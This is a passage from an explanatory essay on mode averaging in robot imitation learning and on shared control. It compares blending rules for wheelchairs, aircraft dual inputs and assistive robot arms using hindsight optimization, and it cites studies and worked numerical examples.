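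Experiments with flow policies fit this account. In tasks with two and four modes, the mapping changed sharply between modes and the policies succeeded in at least 99% of runs. In two tasks with sixteen modes, the mapping changed more slowly, about half the noise values sampled on lines between modes produced invalid paths, and the policies succeeded in 41% and 47% of runs. The tasks with sixteen modes may also be harder for other reasons, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of smoothness.

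### What averaging costs

To test mode averaging directly, Datres and colleagues built four navigation tasks with 1,000 demonstrations each. *Circle* has two routes around obstacles, and *Sequential* has two left-or-right decisions in a row, which makes four routes. *Corridor* has sixteen passages to the same endpoint, and *Radial* has sixteen goals arranged around the starting point. A policy had to predict all 60 steps from one picture received at the start. A run succeeded if the path avoided every obstacle, ended near a valid endpoint and wasn't suspiciously short.

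| Policy | Circle | Sequential | Corridor | Radial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Latent variable with KL penalty | 96% | 94% | 47% | 48% |
| Codebook | 57% | 67% | 52% | 52% |
| Flow | 94% | 91% | 44% | 49% |
| Diffusion | 100% | 89% | 41% | 44% |

Regression produced an averaged path in every task and never succeeded. It seems to have been trained with absolute rather than squared error, but absolute error doesn't prevent averaging when the modes are balanced. The other policies reached nearly all the routes in Corridor and Radial at least once but still failed about half the time, so being able to produce nearly every route wasn't enough to succeed reliably.

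The researchers also ran a test on a surgical robot. The robot had to grasp a piece of bowel in a model abdomen without touching a sensitive spot, which stood for something like a tumor. The bowel had a safe place to grasp on each side of the spot. The researchers recorded 45 demonstrations for each side and gave every policy 20 attempts.

The regression policy reached for the sensitive spot between the two safe places in all 20 attempts and never succeeded. One latent-variable policy had collapsed during training and always chose the same side, yet it succeeded 17 times. Another used both sides about equally but succeeded only 13 times. A flow policy used both sides equally and succeeded 19 times. With 20 attempts per policy, chance could easily explain the difference between 17 and 19, but not the difference between 0 and 17. In this task, mode averaging made every attempt fail, while mode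 collapse did little or no harm, though the overall success rate doesn't show that the collapsed policy never used one side.

### How often demonstrations conflict

These tasks were designed to make demonstrations conflict. In *Much Ado About Noising*, Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025) tested whether such conflicts explain why diffusion and flow policies have done so well in robotics generally, as many researchers had assumed. They compared regression with flow on 28 benchmarks, including tasks with camera images, 3D scans and language instructions. They used the same networks for both kinds of policy because they suspected that earlier studies had given generative policies better ones.

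Regression matched flow on most of the benchmarks. It fell more than 5% behind on only a handful, all of them high-precision tasks such as inserting one part into another. Push-T, a common example of a task with several modes, was not one of them.

Pan and colleagues then looked for separate modes by sampling many actions from flow policies in situations chosen to be ambiguous, such as a Push-T position from which left and right were equally good. The actions formed a single cluster, and in Push-T every path went to the same side. Next they replaced the sampled action with the mean of 64 samples, which should lower the score sharply if the samples fall into separate modes. The score fell only from 0.97 to 0.95 in Push-T, from 0.99 to 0.97 in a kitchen task and from 0.80 to 0.76 in Tool-Hang, a precision task.

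In another test, Pan and colleagues removed conflicts from the training data by having a policy without randomness record new demonstrations. Flow still beat regression, by 72% to 64%, compared with 78% to 58% on the original human demonstrations. They conclude that conflicting demonstrations can't account for the whole advantage, though they allow for some hidden multimodality. Conflicting demonstrations may still account for part of the advantage, since the gap shrank from 20 points to 8.

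Their own explanation is that flow policies refine an action over several steps and train with added noise. To test this, they built a policy that predicts an action, feeds a slightly shrunken copy back into the network and predicts again. It acts without randomness, so it gives one action per observation and can't represent two modes. It performed about as well as flow, scoring 82.2% on one set of language-guided tasks against 81.6% for flow and 78.0% for regression. In unfamiliar situations, both multi-step methods stayed closer to plausible expert actions than regression did, although nobody yet knows why.

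Conflicts may be rare because positions, angles and images vary so much that two demonstrations almost never contain the same observation. If people who start slightly left of center go left and those who start slightly right go right, regression can learn a sharp switch between the two. In the kitchen task, demonstrators completed the subtasks in different orders, and over 1,000 runs regression varied the order about as much as flow did. Pan and colleagues also note that a robot needs only one action that works, not a copy of everything people do. But when they trained regression on data with two actions for the same observation, it too produced an action between them.

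Datres and colleagues reached a similar view of the standard benchmarks. They estimated the number of modes by comparing what demonstrators did next from similar positions, and the method gave the right numbers for their own navigation tasks. Looking 30 steps ahead, they found an average of 1.01 modes in Push-T, 1.03 in LIBERO and 1.07 in Meta-World (two large collections of tasks), 1.23 in the kitchen task, and 2.27 in the tissue-grasping data. Regression scored 93.6% on LIBERO, slightly above flow at 92.3%. On Meta-World it scored 57.7%, well ahead of flow at 34.1% but behind a latent-variable policy at 73.5%, so policies can differ greatly even when the data have almost no conflicts.

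An average close to one mode doesn't rule out an important conflict, because a long task may have only one point where the two ways of doing it diverge. If 2% of the positions had two modes and the rest had one, the average would be 1.02. Datres and colleagues acknowledge that ambiguity may be concentrated at such points. They add that a robot that keeps replanning can recover there, because a small deviation to one side changes what it observes next and may commit it to that side.

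A written request offers fewer such clues. Two managers who want different things can both type "Shorten this for Thursday's meeting", and if the assistant receives nothing else, its input is identical in both cases. This situation is closer to the tissue-grasping task than to most of the 28 benchmarks.

### Several means or several goals

However, the comparison with users is limited because the modes in most of these robot tasks are different means to one goal. The surgeon wants the tissue out of the way and doesn't mind which side the robot grasps, so a policy that has learned to grasp only one side can still do the job. If users had incompatible goals, the same policy would fail anyone who needed the other side.

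Suppose 70% of the demonstrators pass an obstacle on the right and 30% on the left. The table shows how often four policies succeed if either side is acceptable, and how often they succeed if 70% of passengers need to go right, 30% need to go left and the car can't tell them apart.

| Policy | Either side is acceptable | Only the passenger's side is acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Average the two sides | 0% | 0% |
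| Always go right | 100% | 70% |
| Go right 70% of the time, at random | 100% | 58% |
| Find out the passenger's side first | 100% | 100% |

Research on generative policies often aims to copy the demonstrators' proportions, but here doing so serves fewer passengers than always going right. The random policy takes 70% of the right-hand passengers and 30% of the left-hand passengers where they need to go, for a total of 0.7² + 0.3² = 58%. Always going right serves 70%, but it fails every left-hand passenger.

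Demonstrations may not reveal whether the demonstrators had no preference between two actions or had different goals. Recordings of drivers turning left and right at a junction look the same in both cases. Machado and Antonelo trained policies on 34 routes without showing them the intended route, and measured how far each policy drove before it broke a rule. Either turn was acceptable in that test because the car had no set destination.

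An older method, *conditional imitation learning*, adds a command such as "turn left" to the network's input. This separates the two sets of demonstrations, so even ordinary regression doesn't average them, but someone has to supply the right command. A diffusion policy can learn to make both turns without such labels, but the junction alone doesn't show which one a passenger needs.

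## Two controllers whose commands are blended

A passenger can use a joystick to indicate which way they need to go at a road junction, which the junction itself doesn't show. In *shared control*, a person and an autonomous system steer one machine at the same time. Engineers use it in powered wheelchairs, driver assistance and remotely operated robots. *Robot Trajectron V2* (2025) divides shared control into estimating what the user intends, planning a safe way to do it, and combining the plan with the user's own command.

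The standard way to combine them is *linear blending*:

u = K_h · u_h + K_R · u_R, where K_h + K_R = 1.

Here u_h is the person's command, such as the position of a joystick, u_R is the machine's command, and u is what reaches the motors. The weights add up to one, so the designer sets only one number, which can change from moment to moment. *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments* (Trautman, 2015) lists what designers have based this number on, including the machine's confidence in its path, the operator's reliability and the smoothness of the ride. Trautman remarks that much of the research on shared control consists of new rules for setting it.

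Linear blending averages the actions of two controllers, rather than actions for several possible goals. The weights determine how much authority each controller has, and they needn't be probabilities.

### How confidence sets the weights

In Dragan and Srinivasa's *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control* (2013), the robot executes (1 − α)U + αP, where U is the user's input, P is the robot's own policy and α is the *arbitration function*. The user has full control at α = 0, and the robot does at α = 1. Dragan and Srinivasa argue that α should depend on the robot's confidence in itself and in the user, and on who the user is.

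They had tested two such functions in a small experiment, *Assistive Teleoperation for Manipulation Tasks* (2012). Eight students moved their own arms to make a robot grasp the farther of two objects on a table. The robot's confidence was

c = max(0, 1 − d/D),

where d is the distance to the object it was heading for and D is the distance at which confidence reaches zero. A timid version raised α along with c but stopped at a ceiling, so the user never lost control. An aggressive version took control from the user once c passed a threshold. In half the tasks the robot headed for the correct object. In the other half it headed for whichever object was closer, which at first was the wrong one.

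When the robot's policy was wrong, tasks took about 30 seconds longer, and aggressive help did much worse than timid help. On difficult tasks with a correct policy, every user finished faster with aggressive help. Some users said they stopped trusting the aggressive version once they had seen the robot make a mistake, because they couldn't tell from its movements whether it was right.

The confidence formula helps to explain the failures. When someone reaches past a near object for a farther one, the arm moves closer to the wrong target, so c rises even though the robot has predicted the wrong goal. Because the weight is based on c, an error in c also makes the weight wrong.

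### Two safe commands and a collision

Blending two good commands can produce a bad one. Suppose a wheelchair is three meters from the center of a pillar that stands directly ahead. The pillar has a radius of 0.3 meters and the chair is 0.7 meters wide, so the middle of the chair must pass at least 0.65 meters from the pillar's center. The user steers 20° to the left and the planning software steers 20° to the right. On a straight course, either command would take the middle of the chair past the pillar's center at a distance of 3 · sin 20° = 1.03 meters.

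Counting right as positive, the blended heading is

−20K_h + 20(1 − K_h) = 20 − 40K_h degrees.

With equal weights, the chair drives straight at the pillar. With 70% of the weight on the user, it heads 8° to the left and still collides, because its path comes within 0.42 meters of the pillar's center. The chair must head at least 12.5° to one side to clear the pillar, so any user weight K_h between about 19% and 81% causes a collision. These blends are dominated actions, since a coin toss between the two original commands would always avoid the pillar.

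In practice the user would probably notice and push harder to the left. But by then the blended command has brought the chair closer to the pillar. At 1.5 meters away, the chair needs a heading of 26° instead of 12.5°.

Blending can fail here because the pillar splits the safe headings into two ranges. It would be harmless if the safe headings formed a *convex* set, one that contains everything between any two of its members. *A Safety-Aware Shared Autonomy Framework with BarrierIK Using Control Barrier Functions* (2026) describes this failure for robot arms in cluttered spaces and applies safety constraints to the command after blending.

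### Trautman's argument about possible futures

Trautman traces the problem to linear blending's assumption that the person and the machine each have only one possible future. The planner may find two good routes around the pillar, but it sends only the better one to be blended. It chooses that route before considering the user's command, so it may pick the right-hand route even when the left is almost as good and the user is plainly going left.

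The proposed alternative, *probabilistic shared control*, compares whole combinations of future paths. Let h be the person's path, r the robot's, and e the paths of pedestrians and other obstacles. The model gives each combination a probability proportional to

ψ(h, r) · p(h) · p(r, e).

The factor p(h) is the probability of the person's path given their commands so far. The factor p(r, e) is high for combinations in which the robot moves efficiently and hits nobody. The remaining factor measures agreement between person and robot:

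ψ(h, r) = exp(−(h − r)² / 2γ),

where a larger γ tolerates more disagreement. The system finds the most probable combination and executes the robot's part of it.

Linear blending turns out to be a special case. Suppose the system treats the person's command u_h as exact and represents the robot's plans by a single bell curve with mean u_R and variance s. The most probable r is then the one that minimizes

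(r − u_h)² / γ + (r − u_R)² / s.

Setting the derivative to zero gives

r = [s / (s + γ)] · u_h + [γ / (s + γ)] · u_R,

which is linear blending with K_h = s / (s + γ). The weighted average is therefore a reasonable choice when the robot has one good plan and nearby plans are nearly as good.

With the pillar in the way, a single bell curve no longer fits the planner's probabilities. Suppose the planner gives probability 55% to a route 20° to the right, 45% to a route 20° to the left and practically none to driving straight ahead. The user steers 20° left, and γ is 400 squared degrees. The left-hand route matches the user's command and scores 0.45 · 1 = 0.45. The right-hand route is 40° away from it and scores 0.55 · exp(−1600/800) = 0.07, so the chair goes left. It would go right only if the planner gave the left-hand route a probability below about 12%, for example because that side was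 nearly blocked.

A later paper, *Generalized Shared Control versus Classical Shared Control* (Trautman, 2016), summarizes the theorems behind this approach. Linear blending is suboptimal when judged jointly on safety, efficiency and agreement with the operator, and it can turn two safe inputs into a collision even among stationary obstacles. The probabilistic method is optimal by that joint standard, but this is less impressive than it sounds because the standard is the joint probability that the method maximizes. Trautman acknowledges that nobody knows the full joint distribution in advance, so a real system has to approximate it.

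Choosing the most probable plan also differs from weighing outcomes. Trautman interprets a higher probability as a lower cost, and the method is safe only if the model gives dangerous paths a low probability.

### Why a collision guard doesn't repair blending

A simpler remedy, a guard that ignores unsafe commands from the user, wouldn't help at the pillar, because the user's command there is safe. A guard on the blended command could stop the chair before it hit anything, but the user would then be sitting in front of a pillar that either controller alone could have avoided.

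Trautman gives an example in which a guard on the person's commands causes trouble of its own. A robot in a hallway is heading for a service elevator on the far side of a crowd waiting for the passenger elevator. The operator hears the passenger elevator coming, knows the crowd will soon clear, and steers straight ahead. The guard predicts a collision and overrides the operator, so the robot edges along the wall and gets caught among the people boarding. In the same situation, the probabilistic system keeps a path through the crowd as an unlikely option. The operator's command makes that path the best one, and the robot follows it as the hallway empties.

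Trautman presents these cases as illustrations and thought experiments, and this one depends on the operator being right. If the elevator hadn't come, the cautious route along the wall would have been better. In some other cases a guard is enough, as when a startled driver jerks the wheel toward oncoming traffic and the car ignores the input.

### Tests with wheelchairs

Experiments have given Trautman's method only modest support. In *Comparing shared control approaches for alternative interfaces* (2017), Ezeh, Trautman and colleagues had ten able-bodied participants drive a simulated wheelchair through a narrow corridor, an open space and a doorway. The participants used a joystick, a head array (switches in the headrest) or a sip-puff switch, which responds to breathing in and out. Each participant completed every condition once. The table gives the average number of collisions.

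| Interface | No assistance | Linear blending | Probabilistic control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sip-puff switch | 29.00 | 9.40 | 5.36 |
| Head array | 8.55 | 1.33 | 2.20 |

Both methods greatly reduced collisions, and Ezeh and colleagues judged their overall performance similar. With the sip-puff switch, probabilistic control averaged fewer collisions, but the results for linear blending varied so much (a standard deviation of 14 collisions) that the difference may be due to chance. With the head array, participants preferred linear blending, perhaps because it restricted their movements less. Neither method significantly improved driving with the joystick.

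The linear blending in this experiment gave the planner more weight as the chair got closer to an obstacle, up to nearly full control. At the pillar, such a rule would move the weight out of the range that causes a collision, if it acted early enough. The probabilistic version was also simpler than Trautman's theory. It considered many possible movements by the chair but represented the user's intention as a single bell curve or an exact command, so the experiment didn't test what happens when the user may have either of two intentions.

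*Probabilistic vs linear blending approaches to shared control for wheelchair driving* (2017) reports that, in an earlier version of the system, probabilistic control was safer than linear blending, particularly for novices. Another wheelchair study, *Goal Blending for Responsive Shared Autonomy in a Navigating Vehicle*, combined human and robot input to choose the next local destination instead of blending motor commands. Users found this more satisfying than ordinary policy blending, and the chair responded better to their commands.

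### Air France flight 011

In an airliner, both controllers can be people. On 5 April 2022, an Air France Boeing 777 from New York was approaching Paris-Charles de Gaulle in cloud, with the co-pilot flying manually and the captain monitoring. The co-pilot expressed surprise at the aircraft's bank angle and broke off the landing, according to *Serious incident to the Boeing 777 registered F-GSQJ operated by Air France*, a report by BEA, the French air accident investigators. FlightGlobal reported that BEA found that the bank was only about half a degree to the right and found no fault in the flight controls.

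The co-pilot's inputs raised the nose quickly. This surprised the captain, who pushed it down. Both pilots then made inputs on the controls for 53 seconds. *Dual inputs*, a BEA safety article on this and similar incidents, explains that the pilots' two control columns normally move together, but a mechanism separates them when the opposing forces differ by more than 23 kilograms, so that a jam on one side doesn't disable both. The pitch controls separated for 12 seconds, and the roll controls separated twice, briefly. The crew regained control of the flight path and landed on another runway.

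The 777 sets its pitch control surfaces according to the average of the two column positions. If one column is halfway back and the other halfway forward, the average is neutral, which neither pilot is commanding. The averaging mattered only during the 12 seconds when the columns were separated. For the other 41 seconds they were linked in pitch, so averaging their identical positions changed nothing.

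On Flight 011, the aircraft averaged commands from two pilots whose intentions conflicted. No machine was uncertain about a goal. Each pilot knew what they were trying to make the aircraft do, and the averaging rule was fixed in advance. The average wasn't necessarily worse than either command, since a pitch between two reasonable ones may be safe. The situation was dangerous because the pilots were working against each other. BEA found that pilots generally don't know how opposing inputs affect the mechanism, which makes the situation harder to recognize.

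Splitting the controls can be worse than averaging them. On the ATR 72, a turboprop, the two control columns can separate, after which each controls the elevator on its own side and the crew can't reconnect them in flight. In 2014 the captain of an ATR 72 descending toward Sydney took hold of the controls without telling the co-pilot. Their opposing inputs overstressed the aircraft, seriously damaged its tail and injured a member of the cabin crew. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB, 2019) later recommended that Europe's aviation regulator review its design standard with dual inputs in mind.

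### Alarms and priority buttons

Airbus aircraft with electronic sidesticks add the two pilots' inputs instead of averaging them. The total can't exceed the full deflection of one stick, according to documentation from FlyByWire Simulations, a flight-simulator project. If both pilots pull back by 60% of full travel, the average would be 60%, but the Airbus sum is capped at 100%. If one pilot pulls and the other pushes by the same amount, adding and averaging both give zero.

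The more important difference is that Airbus pilots get a warning. Two green lights come on and a voice announces "dual input". A pilot can also press a button on the sidestick to replace the blended command with their own. AviationPros' *Fly-by-wire Primer* (2000) explains that if both pilots press their buttons, the last one to press and hold has priority. Holding the button for 30 seconds locks out the other stick.

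Aircraft with conventional controls usually have no such warning, and their crews rely on one pilot announcing that they are taking over. BEA considers this procedure fragile under stress. When an ATR 72 encountered wind shear while landing in French Polynesia in April 2022, both pilots were still making control inputs after the captain's announcement.

After flight 011, Air France searched its Boeing 777 and 787 flight data for moments when both pilots applied force in pitch for more than a second during manual flight. It found no other separation of the controls in five years. In 2022 the 777 fleet had 0.4 dual inputs per 1,000 flights, mostly short interventions by the monitoring pilot during takeoff or just before touchdown. The airline's Airbus fleet had 0.44 reported cases per 1,000 flights.

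These figures provide no evidence that the alarm prevents dual inputs, though the fleets differ in too many ways for a fair test. BEA credits the alarm with encouraging crews to report dual inputs. It may also shorten them, which a count of occurrences wouldn't show.

### Shifting authority when commands diverge

Some recent robots detect a conflict between commands and change the weights automatically. *BlenDAgger* (Smith, Sun and colleagues, 2026) lets a person correct a robot arm while its policy continues to run. The person's share of control grows when the two commands point in different directions, the policy is in an unfamiliar situation, or the person pushes harder. The system compares the commands' directions using *cosine similarity*, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones.

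Policies trained further on the blended corrections succeeded at least 30 percentage points more often on two real-world tasks than policies trained on corrections in which the person took over completely. Two of the researchers supplied the blended corrections, and the gains were smaller when novices supplied them. Blending can smooth a clumsy correction when the person and the policy are attempting roughly the same movement.

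The formula can still miss a conflict like the one at the pillar. Two headings 40° apart have a cosine similarity of 0.77, because both point mostly forward. If the person pushes at a fifth of full strength and the policy is fully confident, Smith and colleagues' formula gives the policy about 63% of the control. Blending two equally strong commands would then produce a heading 5° to the policy's side, well short of the 12.5° needed. Pushing at half strength solves the problem by giving the person about 96% of the control.

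*Capability-Aware Arbitration for Semantic Intent-Based Shared Control* (2026) instead compares how each command would change the previous blended command. If the chair was going straight, steering left and steering right now count as complete opposites. The robot's weight is

w_R = σ[κ(αβ − τ) − δ],

where σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a weight between 0 and 1. Here α is the system's confidence that it has understood the user's intention, β its confidence that it can do the task, and δ the disagreement between the commands, from 0 to 1. The constants κ and τ set how quickly the weight changes with confidence and at what level. When αβ equals τ, the robot's weight is 50% without disagreement and 27% with complete disagreement. Applied to the pillar, a weight of 27% gives a heading of 9° to the left, and the chair still hits it. Shifting authority toward the user only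 helps if it shifts far enough.

*SAPS* (2026), which blends a user's commands with those of a pretrained robot policy, notes that if the policy goes left around an obstacle and the user goes right, the robot may run objects into the obstacle. One *SAPS* mode therefore lets the user take over completely. *AURA* (2026) also switches control instead of blending it. Its software compares a delivery robot's predicted path with the path the human operator intended, and requests a human takeover if the robot is about to make a wrong turn.

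*A Minimal, Deterministic Approach to Shared Control for Safe Powered Wheelchair Driving*, by Loke, Goh and colleagues, describes a wheelchair that avoids averaging by passing on the user's command unchanged unless it is unsafe. Sensors first limit the speed near an obstacle. If they would have to limit it severely, the software scores 21 headings within 60° on either side of the user's for safety and closeness to the user's command, then follows the best one. In case studies with four wheelchair users, all four liked the system, though its effects varied considerably with the person, the controls and the task. At the pillar, a user who steered safely to the left would go left, because the software has no route of its own to mix in.

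## A robot arm that helps before it knows the target

At the pillar, the user's route and the planner's route split at once, so no single movement suited both. But routes to different goals often begin with the same stretch, and an assistant can cover that stretch before it knows the user's goal. Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell (2015), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization*, did this with a robot arm. A person steers the arm with joysticks toward one of several objects on a table, and software adds movements without first deciding which object the person wants. Javdani, Admoni and colleagues (2017), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming*, extended the method to feeding and gift wrapping.

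Most earlier systems predicted a single goal and helped only once their confidence in it was high, an approach called *predict-then-act*. On a crowded table, the software may be unable to determine which of two objects the user wants until the hand has almost reached one of them, and by then the user has done most of the work.

### How the arm chooses a movement

The software repeats three steps 50 times a second. First, it uses the joystick input to update the probability of each goal. The update assumes that people steer fairly efficiently toward the object they want, so a push that would be inefficient for a goal makes that goal less probable. If the canteen and the cup are equally likely, and a push carries no inefficiency penalty for the canteen but a penalty of two units for the cup, the odds shift toward the canteen by a factor of e², or about 7.4, and its probability rises to 88%.

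The software uses only the joystick input as evidence of the user's target. If it also used the arm's actual path, it would move the arm toward the more likely object and then assign that object a higher probability because the arm had moved that way.

Next, the software calculates Q_g(x, u, a), the expected remaining cost if the hand is at x, the user's input is u, the robot makes movement a and the goal is g. This includes the cost of the movement and the best way to finish afterward. To keep the calculation fast, the software assumes the user lets go of the joystick and the robot finishes alone. Each moment has the same cost far from an object and a lower cost close to it, so the remaining cost is roughly the time still needed.

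Finally, the software looks for the movement with the lowest value of

Σ b(g) · Q_g(x, u, a),

where b(g) is its current belief in goal g. This is weighing outcomes, with costs in place of utilities. In practice the software follows the slope of the sum instead of comparing every possible movement.

The method treats alternative ways of reaching a goal differently from alternative goals. A robot can grasp a ball in many ways, and Javdani and colleagues give an example with 16. Any of them will do, so the method uses the cost of the lowest-cost grasp as the cost of reaching the ball. It averages costs only across objects, because the user wants a particular one.

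### Objects ahead and objects on either side

Suppose two objects are 20 centimeters apart and equally likely to be the target. The robot's hand is 40 centimeters back from the midpoint between them, and the robot tries to minimize the distance its hand still has to travel. The table shows how much closer the first centimeter of movement brings the hand to each object.

| Movement | Closer to the left object | Closer to the right object | Average |
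|---|---|---|---|
| Straight ahead | 0.97 cm | 0.97 cm | 0.97 cm |
| Toward the left object | 1.00 cm | 0.88 cm | 0.94 cm |
| Toward the right object | 0.88 cm | 1.00 cm | 0.94 cm |

Moving straight ahead isn't the best movement for either object, but whichever object the user wants, it's better than choosing between the other two movements by coin toss. It therefore passes the dominance test that steering into the barrier failed.

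The benefit of moving forward shrinks as the hand advances. When the hand is 20 centimeters from the midpoint between the objects, moving one centimeter forward brings it about 0.9 centimeters closer to each object. At 10 centimeters, the gain is about 0.7. Once the hand is directly between the objects, no movement brings it closer to both. Moving a centimeter to the left brings it a centimeter closer to one object and a centimeter farther from the other, so the average gain is zero and the robot waits. If the user's next input raises the left object's probability to 70%, the same movement gains 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 centimeters on average. In this position, the robot's help grows in proportion to the difference between the two probabilities.

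A first step that suits every possible goal is a sound hedge until the paths to those goals diverge. If the robot goes straight ahead for 20 centimeters and then learns the goal, its path is 1.1 centimeters longer than the direct one. If it instead heads for an object picked at random and learns the goal after the same distance, its path is 2.1 centimeters longer on average. But if it goes straight ahead for all 40 centimeters, its path is 8.8 centimeters longer.

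In *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms*, Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues (2026) argue that a robot should help less when it is less certain of the goal. Their proof relies on help becoming more valuable as the robot's belief concentrates on one goal. This is clearly true when the hand is between the objects, but when both objects are far ahead, certainty raises the value of the first centimeter only from 0.97 to 1. Their system learns how much to help from the whole belief, not just the most likely goal. They also prove that using the whole belief has no advantage if every goal calls for the same amount of help.

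### When averaging gives the same movement

Averaging actions would also work in this open space. A step toward the left object and a step toward the right one average to a step straight ahead, and the two steps cancel when the hand is between the objects. *Shared Autonomy Assisted by Impedance-Driven Anisotropic Guidance Field* (2026) describes a robot that computes its command this way, weighting each goal's action by that goal's probability and adding the results.

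The two procedures can differ when there is an obstacle like the pillar, because only the one that weighs outcomes accounts for collisions. Javdani and colleagues left obstacles out of their cost function, so their experiments don't show this advantage. *Robot Trajectron V2* deals with obstacles by predicting several separate paths that the user may intend and using the user's command to update each path's probability.

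The choice of what to minimize matters here, as it did for the thermostat. Javdani and colleagues note that an earlier system by Kris Hauser also planned for several goals at once, but used squared distance to simplify the calculation. Suppose the hand is between the two objects, the left one has a 70% chance of being the target, and the user gives no further input. Minimizing the expected squared distance would stop the hand 4 centimeters left of the middle, where it could grasp neither object. Minimizing the expected distance would take it all the way to the left object.

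### Grasping, eating and wrapping gifts

In the first study, ten people with experience in robotics used two joysticks to grasp a canteen, a block and a cup. They grasped each object once with the new method and once with Dragan and Srinivasa's predict-then-act blending. They were faster with the new method and moved the joysticks less.

However, participants didn't like the new method better. Their average rating was 2.9 on a scale from 1 (prefer blending) to 7 (prefer the new method), although with ten people this lean toward blending could be due to chance. They felt significantly more in control with blending, and one complained that the new method seemed to have "a mind of its own". Some participants let the robot do most of the work and only corrected its course, while others kept pushing against it.

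For the feeding study, Javdani and colleagues recruited 23 able-bodied people and analyzed results from 22. Each participant had to line up a fork held by the robot above one of three bites of food. The joystick controlled only two directions at a time, so participants had to switch among three modes to move and turn the fork. They made five attempts with each of four methods: no assistance, predict-then-act blending, the new method, and full autonomy, in which the robot chose the bite itself.

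Predict-then-act assisted only 31% of the time and took an average of 29.4 seconds to reach the confidence level it needed to start. With the new method, participants finished lining up the fork in an average of 18.5 seconds. The most tedious part was turning the fork to point downward, which came first and was the same for all three bites. The new method could help with this immediately, whereas predict-then-act usually started only after the user had finished it.

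Participants succeeded more often with the new method than with blending or no assistance, and eight of them never had to switch modes. They liked it better than blending and ranked it higher, though they again felt less in control. Full autonomy was fastest, but one participant objected that "it did not account for the marshmallow I wanted". The new method had trouble at the end of the movement. If the software's estimate of the bite's position was slightly off, the arm kept pulling the fork back to the wrong place while the user tried to correct it.

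The two studies suggest that people accept a loss of control more readily when early help spares them tedious work. The grasping task required little turning of the hand, and blending could do that turning near the end. But the participants and the controls also differed between the studies, so the comparison doesn't isolate the reason.

In the third study, a robot and a person worked side by side. The person tied ribbons around four boxes while the robot stamped them, and the two could not easily work on the same box. Javdani and colleagues recruited 28 people but had to exclude some from each analysis. The robot using the new method favored boxes that the person probably wasn't about to use and changed course as its prediction changed. Its hand never came within 8 centimeters of the person's, while a robot that committed to a box once its prediction reached 50% confidence came that close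 0.44% of the time. But the task took 65.9 seconds with the new method, compared with 60.6 with the committing robot and 58.6 with one that followed a fixed order. The new method spent longer on replanning and used a less efficient motion planner.

### What users feel and what they can see

People can feel less in control even when a robot isn't hedging across goals. In *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy* (Collier, Narayan and Admoni, 2025), 24 people steered an arm that helped them toward a single known position. More help improved their performance but weakened their sense that their own actions were controlling the arm.

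But the user can't tell from a shared first step which goal the robot has inferred. In *Legible Shared Autonomy*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this with 20 people and two objects in almost the same direction. They paused each trial halfway and asked participants whether the robot had understood their intention. With ordinary assistance, which took the shortest path to the most likely object, participants said yes in 38% of trials. When the robot chose movements that clearly pointed to one object, they said yes in at least 96%.

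Liu and colleagues then had 15 people use a real arm. The clearer movements reduced joystick effort by 27%, but the task took 11.1 seconds instead of 9.9 because the arm no longer followed the shortest path. They didn't test what happens when the robot is confident about the wrong target. A clearer movement toward that target could be harder to correct.

### Why the arm never asks

Javdani and colleagues model the task as a *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP), a standard way to describe a series of decisions when part of the situation is hidden. Here the user's goal is hidden, and the joystick inputs are clues to it. An ideal solution would account for everything the robot might learn later and how it would then act, but that is too much to compute for an arm that can move continuously in any direction.

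They therefore use an approximation called *hindsight optimization*, or QMDP, which assumes that the robot will know the goal for certain after its next movement. The estimated cost of finishing from position x is then

Σ b(g) · V_g(x),

where V_g(x) is the lowest possible cost if the goal is known to be g. This estimate is never higher than the true expected cost, because a robot that knows the goal can always do at least as well as one that doesn't.

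A robot has no reason to ask about the user's goal if it expects to learn it anyway. Suppose the hand is between two equally likely objects, each 10 centimeters away, and moves at 10 centimeters per second. The user gives no more input until the hand reaches an object. Asking a half-second question and then moving to the right object takes 1.5 seconds. Guessing takes one second if the guess is right and three if it is wrong, for an average of two. But under the approximation, the robot assumes it will learn the goal after moving left for a tenth of a second. It estimates a total of 0.1 + ½(0.9 + 1.1) = 1.1 seconds, so it moves without asking.

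*Hindsight is Only 50/50* (2018) explains that such methods choose only actions that would be optimal if the hidden facts were known. They therefore never ask the user about the goal, since asking would be pointless if the goal were known. Javdani and colleagues accept this limitation because the user keeps providing information by constantly steering, and because constant questions would be frustrating.

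Other planners explicitly model when the robot expects to learn the answer. *Contingency Games for Multi-Agent Interaction* (Peters et al., 2023) calls this the *branching time*. Until then, the robot's plans for all the possible intentions of the people around it must be identical, and afterward they can differ. In these terms, hindsight optimization always puts the branching time right after the next movement. *Cascaded consensus splitting for multi-branch contingency games* (Lechardoy, de las Heras Molins and colleagues, 2026) allows a separate branching time for each person or vehicle whose intention is unclear. In 100 simulated encounters, this raised the success rate from 66% to 94%. In these games, the uncertainty is about what others will do, not what a user wants from the robot, but the plans also begin with the same actions.

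Javdani and colleagues' method also needs a fixed list of goals, and a goal missing from the list has no effect on the weighted sum. Fu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks*, use a language model to propose new goals as the scene changes. Their robot tracks several goals but helps with only the most likely one, once that goal's probability exceeds 80%. Even then, the robot's command gets a weight of 10%. If the user's input points away from the actions for all the proposed goals, the robot stops helping. Eleven of 12 participants preferred this system to three alternatives. Participants took about as long as they did without help but spent less of that time steering. So a cautious version of predict-then-act can still please users, although this study didn't compare it with help for several goals at once.

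*Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Ghose, Gitelson et al., 2025) describes a cooking robot that combines steps useful for several dishes with questions about which dish the person wants. In the paper's example, a person asks for a quick Italian dinner and starts boiling water. The robot fetches pasta, then asks whether the person wants red or white sauce. It asks only when its uncertainty about the dish outweighs the disruption of interrupting. In 967 simulated cooking sessions, the robot took an average of 4.9 unnecessary steps without questions and 4.1 with them, or 3.1 with questions and a larger language model. It asked roughly two questions per meal, and meals took about 23 steps.

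## A reward model trained on people who want different things

The cooking robot works with one person and can ask which dish they want. A chatbot learns much of its behavior from the choices of many people, and the records of those choices usually leave out what each person was trying to get.

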